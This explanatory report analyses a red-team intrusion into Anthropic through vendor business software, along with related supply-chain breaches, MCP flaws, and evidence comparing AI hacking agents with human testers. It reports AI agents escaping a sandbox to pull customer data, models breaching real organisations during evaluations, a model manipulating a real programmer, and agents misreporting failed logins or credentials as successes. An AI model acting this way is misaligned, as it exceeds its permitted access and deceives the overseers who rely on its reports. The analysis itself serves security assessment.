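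The largest case by number of organisations affected involved LiteLLM, a software package that programmers use to connect their code to AI models. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported more than 2,500 affected organisations in August 2026. The victims had only installed the package, and a compromised security scanner exposed their cloud keys. The attackers got in through a component of programmers' code, so their route was less like Cathedral's than the thefts from Salesforce databases were.

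The breach at Fireworks AI is closer, both in kind and in time. Fireworks runs AI models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, follows the consequences at three customers:

- **Uber.** On 7 October an intruder used Fireworks's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, adds up notices from three states to 7,870 people, and expects more because two other states gave no count.
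- **Cursor.** The maker of this AI coding tool had given Fireworks a key to a store of records of coding agents' work. The records contained credentials, and these led to a tampered Claude Code extension that Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours on 29 October.
- **Notion.** The intruders got transcripts of AI chats from fewer than 1% of workspaces in this office application. Nobody could attribute most of the transcripts to a particular customer, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

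Fireworks was also breached through its own supplier. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that on 24 October intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. Fireworks has not explained how it lost control of its credentials. David also cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

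Another case involves WorkOS, which provides log-in services to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Antipov's *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера* (2026). An intruder took names, addresses, phone numbers and fragments of correspondence from its internal systems. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) traces the access to a security researcher whose AI agent had escaped its testing environment.

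Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. WorkOS noticed only five days later, on 30 October, when the agent retrieved records in bulk and the number of queries jumped. Cathedral had already reported its findings to Anthropic by 25 October, so this intrusion is very unlikely to have been Cathedral's route. But it is a second case in one month of an AI agent gaining access to sales data.

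### Connections for AI assistants

A program that summarises sales calls needs a few permissions, which rarely change. Companies tend to connect an AI assistant to more systems because it may have to read a file and then change a cloud server. Many make these connections with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and donated to a foundation in December 2025. An MCP server is a program that connects the assistant to another system and carries out the assistant's requests.

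In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security described flaws in software of this sort. It reported no breach of Anthropic's systems. Noa Hen, a co-founder of the firm, told Matthews that the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP, not from the standard itself.

The best-supported finding is that the researchers got past some of the identity checks in the MCP server of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and carried out unauthorised operations in a test account. AWS confirmed the flaw on 27 October and told users to upgrade. Three more flaws, in a tool that lets assistants work with code repositories, could expose confidential source code and login credentials. Another flaw, in the open-source AI platform Ruflo, could expose private networks.

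Some of these product flaws do harm only in combination with certain customer settings, which can be harmless on their own. Whether the code tool leaks anything depends on how a company has installed it, and the danger from Ruflo also depends on its configuration.

Alt Security's work is weaker evidence of actual harm than the Drift case, because the researchers ran controlled experiments and Matthews describes no victims of these flaws. It is more useful for judging future risk. Developers had released fixes for the five vulnerabilities the firm had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately still had no fix. Hen also said that almost every company now has its own MCP server. She may be exaggerating, but even half would mean a great many new integrations.

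Nothing public connects these flaws with Cathedral's test. Anthropic wrote the standard, which makes it less directly responsible for the flaws than a company running a vulnerable system. Hen said that no specific company or laboratory was to blame and praised Anthropic for handing the standard over, but she complained that AI companies release such standards before the industry has settled on safe ways to use them.

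### Who is responsible

When thieves used Gainsight's applications to get at its customers' data, Salesforce said in a notice that the applications were "installed and managed directly by customers" (quoted in Paganini, 2025, *Salesforce alerts users to potential data exposure via Gainsight OAuth apps*). That was accurate, and Microsoft agrees that no flaw in Salesforce itself caused the thefts. But Salesforce still had a role, because it had offered the applications in its marketplace and had the power to cancel all their tokens at once, which it used.

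Between the vendor and the customer, control divides roughly like this:

| What went wrong | What the vendor controls | What the customer controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product flaw | The code, and how soon a repair arrives | How much the program can read if it fails |
| Vendor breach | Its staff accounts and servers, and how soon it tells customers | Which data the vendor gets in the first place |
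| Stolen token | How it stores the tokens customers entrust to it | Where a token works, and whether anyone watches for odd use |
| Over-wide permissions | What the program asks for at the start | What it approves, and when it disconnects the program |

The vendor decides when to tell its customers about a breach, and until then they may not know to look for one. Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October and told Uber on the 9th, two days after the intruder had read Uber's data. It did not tell Notion until 2 November, nine days after the later of its two breaches, and took another four days to say that intruders might have reached customer data.

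The Uber case also shows how much can depend on the customer. Fireworks lost the credentials, but it did not decide what they gave access to. According to David, Uber had built the cloud environment that held the licence data, and Uber's own alerts never fired. Uber nonetheless referred some questions about the theft to Fireworks. Stan finds it unclear why a company that runs AI models had such data at all.

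Cursor similarly gave Fireworks access to records that still contained passwords and keys. Another common failing among customers is leaving old connections in place. Microsoft observes that organisations often set up a program for a single use and rarely remove it, so its permissions remain available to anyone who finds a way to use them.

OpenAI has already defended itself by saying that a failure happened in another company's software. In November 2025 an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, a company OpenAI used to analyse visits to its website for developers. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers. OpenAI wrote in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems."

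That was true, but OpenAI still treated choosing and supervising its vendors as part of its job. It notified the people affected, stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its vendors and raised its security requirements for all of them.

When someone's phone number or salary leaks through a vendor's software, "It was not our software" is a poor answer to that person. It is a good answer to whether the company's own engineers wrote bad code, but the company still chose the vendor and connected it to the data. The person affected usually had no say in that choice and may never have heard of the vendor.

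A customer usually can't inspect a vendor's code or server rooms. Some programs don't work without broad access, so a customer that won't grant it has to do without the program. A small firm has little hope of negotiating. It seems fair to judge customers only by what they could control, and to excuse them for an error in the vendor's code that no reasonable check would have found.

This defence is weaker for Anthropic than for most companies. Vendors have good reason to listen to such a large and well-known customer, and Anthropic already knew from the Mythos case that outsiders could get in through a supplier. Its conduct in October was better than the defence alone would suggest, because it shut off the software and told federal officials instead of leaving the matter to the vendor.

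In April Anthropic saw no sign that the outsiders had got past a vendor's environment, but in October it confirmed that Cathedral had been in its own sales, human resources and IT systems. Vendors may have written those systems, but the information in them belonged to Anthropic, its staff and its business partners.

A list of the permissions that the affected programs held on the day Cathedral got in would help a lot in dividing the blame between the vendor and Anthropic. Most of the fault lies with the vendor if each program could read only what it needed, but if a sales tool could open recruiters' files or researchers' chats, much of the fault is Anthropic's, however bad the vendor's code was.

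## How much the AI agents contributed

Cathedral credits its AI agents with finding the weaknesses in the business software, but skilled people might have found them as quickly and for the same money.

### What "under 12 hours" measures

Accounts of Cathedral's draft differ on what the agents had finished by the end of the 12 hours. 凤凰网 writes that they had found access paths. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian report, says that they gained access after running for less than 12 hours. Agents can find a path hours before they use it. Neither account specifies whether the time was measured to the first path or until the agents had reached everything on Cathedral's list.

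It is just as unclear when the 12 hours began. The figure excludes the days of failed attempts that Anthropic describes, but those days may have helped, since someone who studies a company's web addresses and log-in pages for days is likely to learn which vendors it uses. If Cathedral gave the agents a list of vendors, part of the search took place before the 12 hours began. The figure also excludes the time Cathedral needed to build its agents, but that seems fair, because the length of a human tester's test doesn't include the tester's years of training.

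The 12 hours of elapsed time may also represent much more than 12 hours of work. Ten agents running in parallel would do 120 hours of work in that time, and Cathedral has not said how many it ran. Elapsed time matters to defenders because it is how long they have to notice and react. The total work and its cost matter more for judging whether agents are better than people, since a company could also assign ten people to the job.

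Most importantly, Cathedral has not published a human baseline, a measure of how long skilled testers would take to do the same task without agents. Most readers don't know how long a break-in usually takes, so without a baseline they can't judge whether "under 12 hours" is fast.

### AI agents beside professional testers

The best available comparison suggests that 12 hours is not unusual. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional testers and several AI systems test the computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines and was in use at the time. Each professional had up to ten hours of active work, and all ten found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them system- or administrator-level access.

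The comparison with Anthropic is loose. The testers started with an ordinary student's account and weren't allowed to attack outside vendors' systems, so they couldn't try the kind of route Cathedral's agents took. Still, professionals evidently don't need AI agents to get deep into a large network within a long working day.

The researchers also built their own AI system, ARTEMIS. One model acts as a supervisor and assigns tasks to as many helper agents as it needs, and a separate component checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. Specialists call this kind of software around a model a *scaffold*. One version of ARTEMIS used only OpenAI's GPT-5. The other used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

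Each finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. Anyone who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost some of the points for difficulty. These are some of the places in the ranking, which covers the ten people and the five AI set-ups that found anything:

| Place | Who | Submissions | Share valid | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
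| 1 | Best human tester | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best human tester | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring human tester | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It earned more points than the overall winner for the severity of its findings (54 against 44) but far fewer for their difficulty (41 against 67). It also made more mistakes than most of the professionals, eight of whom submitted nothing invalid.

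The paper's abstract gives a price of $18 an hour for "certain" versions of ARTEMIS, against $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and nearly half its findings were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, only $1 less than a professional.

The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in a third scaffold, CyAgent. Claude Code refused the task, but the same Claude model did it in ARTEMIS. Cathedral's own engineering may therefore have contributed as much as whichever model it used.

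ARTEMIS was good at following up leads. Whenever a scan turned up something interesting, it sent a helper to investigate, and at one point eight were working at once. One of the best human testers, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that human testers gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load its page. But it struggled with graphical interfaces, and so missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten human testers found. It also reported failed log-ins as successful because it misread the server's reply.

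In a follow-up experiment, Lin and colleagues picked four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. With hints, it found each of the four at least once. This suggests that it could break in but often didn't recognise where to look. If someone at Cathedral told the agents to try the recruiting software, that person may have done the part that agents find hardest.

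The study included only ten people, too few for firm statistics, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. More importantly, the models date from 2025, so the study probably underestimates the agents available to Cathedral in autumn 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a live network with newer models.

### What newer models do on simulated networks

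The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds imitation company networks called *cyber ranges* and has models attack them without human help. Fully taking over one range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

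AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10.

A small improvement at each step can greatly raise the success rate of a long attack. If each of the 32 steps works independently and with the same probability *p*, the whole attack works with probability *p*³². A success rate of 30% then requires *p* to be about 96.3%, and a rate of 60% requires about 98.4%. Under these simplified assumptions, a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of complete break-ins. An access path is also a chain of steps, so a slightly more reliable model may succeed where its predecessor usually failed.

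The Last Ones is a fairly easy target, small and weakly defended, with a route in that AISI planted on purpose. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

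| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest single run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Cathedral ran its test between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Models went from never solving this range to always solving it within a few months, so it matters which model Cathedral used. If it was about as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, its success would suggest that the target was easy or that humans helped a lot. If it was as strong as GPT-6 Astra, it would be easy to believe that the agents worked alone.

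Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching and responding. A setup mistake by AISI also gave the models some access to internal systems from the start, so they began much like an intruder with a foothold, though without log-in details. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies for the public.

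Zero Energy also has no cloud systems, while most sales and recruiting software now runs in the cloud. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can work through a protected network on its own, but weaker evidence of how well it would search the kind of software Cathedral's agents exploited.

### Intrusions into real organisations

Real intrusions involve defenders and messy conditions that simulations lack, but it is often harder to tell which work was done by humans and which by AI. Anthropic said that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. The Chinese hackers chose the targets and made a few other decisions, such as whether to move from scouting to attack. Only a few of the roughly 30 attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained log-in details that did not work.

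Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. They complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to check, and noted that the hackers relied largely on ordinary, freely available tools. Even if the percentage is right, it measures the share of the work, and a few decisions about whom to attack and when to go ahead may matter more than thousands of routine commands.

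The same difficulty arises with the ethical hackers who used Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026. A single joint success doesn't show whether either the hackers or the model would have failed without the other. Cathedral's test has the same problem.

Accidents are better evidence of what agents can do without direction, because nobody was steering the agents towards a real target. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) recounts how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during the summer of 2026, while their developers or outside testers were evaluating their security skills. Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies in one such test.

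AISI had its own incident while comparing two cyber ranges, on which it ran seven models a total of 122 times. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, which took place between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real programmer.

Agents can therefore get into real organisations without anyone telling them to. This makes Cathedral's account more believable, since its agents at least had permission to try. But Martin writes that in most of the summer's cases, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A competent person could have done the same, so these cases are evidence of independence more than of unusual skill.

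### Cost, breadth, speed and novelty

AI agents might improve on human intruders by being cheaper or faster, searching more widely, or finding things that people would miss. They can have some of these advantages without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The case for lower cost is the strongest. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 for Zero Energy, which would buy less than three hours of a professional's time at $60 an hour. No human completion time is available for comparison, but AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and it seems very unlikely that one person would get through it in three hours.

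In capture-the-flag puzzles, competitors break into a small practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares an agent system called CAI with human experts on 54 of them. CAI's model fees came to $109, compared with $17,218 for the equivalent human labour. That ratio overstates the savings on real work, because every puzzle has a solution by design, while a real tester spends many paid hours on systems that turn out to be secure.

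Neither figure includes the people who set up the agents and check their findings. An agent that is wrong about half the time makes a lot of work for a company that wants a reliable list of its flaws. These errors are less of a problem for an intruder. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose argument Martin summarises, points out that attackers get a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't. An agent can keep trying until one works, though it can misread even this signal, as ARTEMIS did when it took failed log-ins for successes.

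The evidence for breadth is also good. Agents can follow many leads at once and don't neglect the tedious ones, which suits a search through dozens of business programs and the connections between them. If the agents gave Cathedral a real advantage, it most likely came from this breadth.

But a varied group of people also searches widely. The ten professionals in the university study found 49 different valid vulnerabilities between them, most of which only one or two people found. The better version of ARTEMIS found nine. More copies of it would have found more, but copies of the same model may well miss the same vulnerabilities.

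The speed of AI agents is hard to judge. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the best models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the AI research group Epoch AI. But the company sells protection against such attacks, so it may benefit from a high estimate. In the university study, ARTEMIS typically went longer between findings than the people did.

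The fall from 42.6 to 15.4 hours on Zero Energy suggests that newer models are quicker. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. AI probably does make intruders faster, but Cathedral's figure is weak evidence of this, because people without agents can also get into large networks in that time.

The record on novelty is the most complicated. Epoch AI separates finding a vulnerability from developing an *exploit*, a working way to take advantage of it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) on an index that combines about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development.

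The gain in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so some of the rise may come from more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software that earlier AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

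By autumn there was stronger evidence that AI agents could do something new. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra, working on its own in a test, discovered two *zero-day* vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. In AISI's Zero Energy range, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

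In September, GPT-6 Astra still failed the hardest challenges set by Irregular, an AI security company that tests models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the three lower categories.

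None of this shows that Cathedral's agents found anything ingenious. The vendor had to issue a fix, so the flaw may well have been new to it, but it could still have been elementary, such as a page that doesn't check who is requesting it. The general approach was not new, because thieves had been getting at companies' data through vendors' software for more than a year.

Most likely, the agents did most of the searching cheaply, but a good team of human testers would have found the same paths at greater expense. If so, Cathedral is right to worry about the low cost, because a cheap search can be repeated against thousands of companies that no skilled team would have bothered with. Cathedral has not shown that its agents could do anything a skilled team could not.

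### What Cathedral would have to publish

Cathedral could settle much of this without naming the vendor. It would need to publish, or show to an independent reviewer:

- a log of the agents' actions with times, from the start of the search to each system they reached
- everything the agents knew about Anthropic at the start, including whatever Cathedral had learned in the failed days
- every instruction that people gave during the run
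- the models, the number of agents and the total cost
- the attempts that failed, at Anthropic or anywhere else

How much the agents contributed depends mostly on how specific their instructions were. They did nearly all the work if they were told to "look for ways into this company", but very little if they were told to "try this setting in this recruiting program".

Anthropic could check part of the log against its own records. Steady requests at all hours, several a second, would suggest automation, but they wouldn't prove that a language model was deciding what to do next, because testers have long used simple scripts that run at the same pace.

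Even a complete log would cover only one run, so it couldn't show how reliably the agents can break in. When Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, it succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts, and anyone who saw only one of the successes would have thought it far more reliable than it was. Cathedral would have to run the agents several times from the same starting point, without human help, and report how often they got in.

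A test of how much the agents contributed would also have to give the same task to people without agents. They can't repeat the intrusion at Anthropic, because the vendor has fixed its software, but the vendor could set up the old version with invented data. Lin and colleagues paid their ten testers $2,000 each, or $20,000 in total, which is a small sum for a company that has raised $160 million.

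If several testers found a path within 12 hours, the agents would mainly have lowered the cost of the intrusion. If none found one in two weeks, about the length of an ordinary penetration test, Cathedral would have good evidence that its agents can do something skilled people can't.

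## What the exposed information is worth to a rival or a foreign state

The harm from a break-in depends more on what the intruder finds than on how fast it happens. Losing the plan for a new model can do far more damage than losing sales contacts. Anthropic's denial about model weights, source code and customers' conversations is probably true, but it does not cover what the company knows about how to build better models.

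### What an AI company has worth stealing

This table ranks the main assets by their likely value to a foreign state. The order is a judgment, and neighbouring rows could easily change places.

| Asset | What a thief could do with it | Whether Cathedral reached it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Run the finished model and remove its safeguards | No, according to Anthropic |
| Research methods and results | Build a better model with fewer failed experiments | Unknown; the Slack messages may contain some |
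| Source code | Copy training methods exactly, or look for flaws | No, according to Anthropic |
| Customers' data | Spy on customers, or train another model on Claude's replies | Business contacts and basic account records but no conversations, according to Anthropic |
| Plans | Anticipate releases, outbid the company for chips, or trade in its shares | Unknown; the meeting transcripts may contain some |
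| Staff records | Hire people away, impersonate them, or choose whom to bribe | Salaries and job offers, according to Cathedral |

Model weights are the most valuable thing to steal because they save the thief the whole cost of training. A thief with enough chips to run the model can train away its refusals and use it for purposes such as hacking, without Anthropic seeing. But weights lose their value quickly. A state that had stolen GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 would have been well behind by November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

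Research methods stay valuable longer because they also apply to the next model. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 ideas for cheaper training, each at the same cost, and one works. A rival that learns which one worked can get the same result for a twentieth of the cost. Learning which 19 failed also helps, because the rival can avoid testing them.

An American competitor would probably prefer the methods to the weights. It could hardly sell a stolen model, because too many of its employees would know, and the theft of an idea is much harder to prove. A foreign intelligence service wouldn't have this problem with the weights. It might also rank customers' conversations higher than they are in the table, if the customers include government departments or arms manufacturers.

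Prosecutors have already brought criminal cases over this kind of knowledge. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced an indictment accusing Linwei Ding of moving Google's AI trade secrets to his personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China.

### The Slack messages about advanced models

The Slack messages are the hard case. No public account describes what they contained, how many there were or who wrote them.

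The Slack messages could have been valuable because researchers use chat to tell each other what worked, often long before anyone writes it up. If a researcher wrote that a new mixture of training data beat the old one at every model size, that one sentence could save a rival weeks of experiments. Chatbot accounts can hold similar information, since people ask chatbots about their work. Yildirim notes that the ethical hackers who got into OpenAI in September exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts.

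Messages can also help with a further attack, even if they contain no research. They may contain passwords and keys, like the support cases that the Drift thieves searched. Names and small facts can help too. For example, an intruder who learns from Slack that the engineer who looks after the training machines is waiting for a call from IT can phone her and pose as IT.

But there are good reasons to doubt that these particular messages were worth much:

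- A discussion of advanced models could be a salesperson asking when the next one comes out.
- The agents came in through business tools. A recruiting program normally needs only the recruiters' channels, though an IT tool may be able to read almost everything.
- A stray message lacks the code, data and experience that make an idea work in practice.
- Ideas already move between companies when people change jobs. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, had previously worked at OpenAI, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*.

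The last point matters less for a foreign state, which can't hire from American laboratories as easily as those laboratories hire from each other. The same message would therefore be worth more to the Chinese government than to OpenAI.

The value of the exposed information also depends on how many messages an intruder could have read. Suppose that one message in 10,000 contains a useful secret (an invented figure). An intruder who opens 20 at random to prove they have access has about a 0.2% chance of seeing one, but is almost certain to get one by copying 100,000. If Cathedral kept its access to a minimum, as it says, it probably learned nothing that a rival would pay for, although a spy who used the same path would have copied everything.

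The channels that the path opened are a better measure of the danger than the amount Cathedral read. Anthropic could publicly describe those channels without revealing any messages.

### The recording device at OpenAI

A criminal case at OpenAI suggests that somebody thought internal conversations were worth a serious risk. On 30 September 2026, a recording device wrapped in toilet paper turned up plugged into the back of a television in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company.

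ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Office cameras had shown Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorised to enter, about six times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. He had also used a productivity tool to look up building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars.

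Prosecutors allege that someone used room calendars, which are mundane business data, to help decide where to put a microphone.

OpenAI told reporters that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken "model weights, source code, or customer data". Anthropic's denial about Cathedral covers almost the same three things. OpenAI's reassurance leaves out conversations, which a microphone in a meeting room is there to capture. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) adds that OpenAI had evidence of plans for more devices elsewhere in the building.

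Cathedral says its agents reached transcripts of Anthropic's meetings. A transcript contains much of what a hidden recorder would capture, and nobody has to enter the building to steal it. But executives used the room at OpenAI, and these transcripts may have come from much less important meetings.

Alfozan is charged with intercepting conversations, or trying to, but the charge is unproven and the complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings. The FBI is exploring whether he meant to offer information to the Saudi government, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Yildirim links to. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the court he was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, and that a judge ordered him held without bail in October.

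The Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI was out on bond by 25 November (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). By early December, prosecutors wanted him back in custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026). His lawyer replied that he had kept to the conditions of his $1 million bond and was not a flight risk (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

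### Coxon's remark about Slack

Coxon's resignation has also become part of the story, but it is weaker evidence about Slack than it first appears. 凤凰网 reports that he criticised Anthropic for, among other things, relying on conventional commercial software. Calcalist quotes his actual sentence, in which he calls joining the race to build AI that surpasses people "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

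"Slack" here seems to be shorthand for a decision that a company makes internally. Coxon was objecting to who decides, and his objection would apply even if Anthropic's chat software were perfectly secure. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also reads him as arguing that private companies should not make such a decision alone. Coxon may have complained about the software's security elsewhere, but he was not doing so here.

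Coxon is more relevant to how much stolen research might be worth. He spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He expects AI systems to be able to "hack anything" soon. He probably means it, since Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his Anthropic shares to leave.

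If he is even partly right, research that brings such systems closer is worth far more to a state than an ordinary trade secret. Its theft could also make everyone less safe, even if nobody used it in an attack. Coxon says that people at Anthropic understand the danger but continue because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. A company with a comfortable lead can slow down for safety work, but if a rival steals its methods, the lead shrinks and slowing down becomes harder to justify.

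Coxon also wrote that senior people in the industry express more fear in private than in public. A hostile government could leak private messages expressing such fear to embarrass Anthropic, even if they revealed nothing about its models. The damage might be modest, since some employees already voice these fears publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

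### What separation protects

A company can limit the harm from a break-in by separating its office systems from its research systems. If it does this well, the recruiting software has no connection to the machines that hold the model weights, and office accounts can't log in to those machines. An intruder in the recruiting software would then have to break into the research systems separately.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard, AI Safety Level 3, and described protections for its model weights. These included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

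The speed limit works because weights are enormous. A model with a trillion numbers, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Copying it through a connection limited to one megabit per second (an invented figure) would take 8 million seconds, or about three months, which gives the defenders plenty of time to notice. But a 500-word message would take only about a fortieth of a second over the same connection.

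The best protection for weights does almost nothing to protect ideas. People also carry ideas across any barrier between systems. If a researcher sees a result on a protected machine and tells a colleague about it on Slack, the result is then only as secure as Slack.

The 2025 standard was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, among others, from stealing model weights. It explicitly excluded states that single Anthropic out and develop new methods to attack it. It also did not promise the same protection for office chat. Anthropic has since revised its policy, so its present commitments may differ.

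### Office systems and weights on one scale

The American research institute RAND has a scale that helps to compare the two. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues set out five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to a type of attacker that the defences would probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the defences should usually stop | Rough limit of the effort behind one attack |
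| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

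Anthropic's 2025 standard comes closest to level 3, but the office systems Cathedral got into probably fell short of that, and perhaps of level 2, at least along the route it used. Cathedral needed several days of failed attempts and then less than 12 hours, which is well within the time allowed for a level 2 attack. It may have used more people or money than level 2 assumes, since it has disclosed neither.

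RAND designed the scale for model weights, so using it this way stretches it. A sales database can reasonably have weaker protection than a model, but that weaker protection becomes a problem when research ends up in systems protected at the same level.

AI agents have also changed what the sums in the last column can buy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for solving AISI's hardest network was $168, so $10,000 would now pay for nearly 60 such runs. An attacker would still need a comparable model without the public safeguards. But a company that met level 2 against the hackers of 2024 may no longer meet it.

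### From business data to the models

A foreign state could probably have got into the same business systems and taken useful information. Names, contact details and account records can make an impersonation more convincing, and Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached records of that kind.

The path could plausibly have exposed research secrets too, but confirming this requires evidence about what the affected programs could read. The loss to national security was small if they could read only recruiters' and salespeople's channels. If they could read researchers' channels, a spy might have followed Anthropic's work for months, and the official's alarm would be justified even though the model weights were not taken.

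The conclusion that the weights were at risk needs much more. Starting from the business systems, a thief would have to:

1. find a working credential, or a person to deceive, that leads to the research systems
2. get into those systems
3. obtain or forge the second person's approval
4. copy an enormous file out before anyone stops it

Nobody has publicly shown that Cathedral's access would have made any of these steps possible. The first is the most plausible, because thieves have often found credentials in business data. The other three would require getting past defences that Cathedral is not reported to have tested. It is not publicly known whether its failed attempts on Anthropic's own software included the systems around the weights.

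In 2025 Anthropic's own security standard did not cover determined attacks by states. That exclusion is a stronger basis for the official's fear of China than the intrusion is, and it would have been just as worrying if Cathedral had never found a way in.

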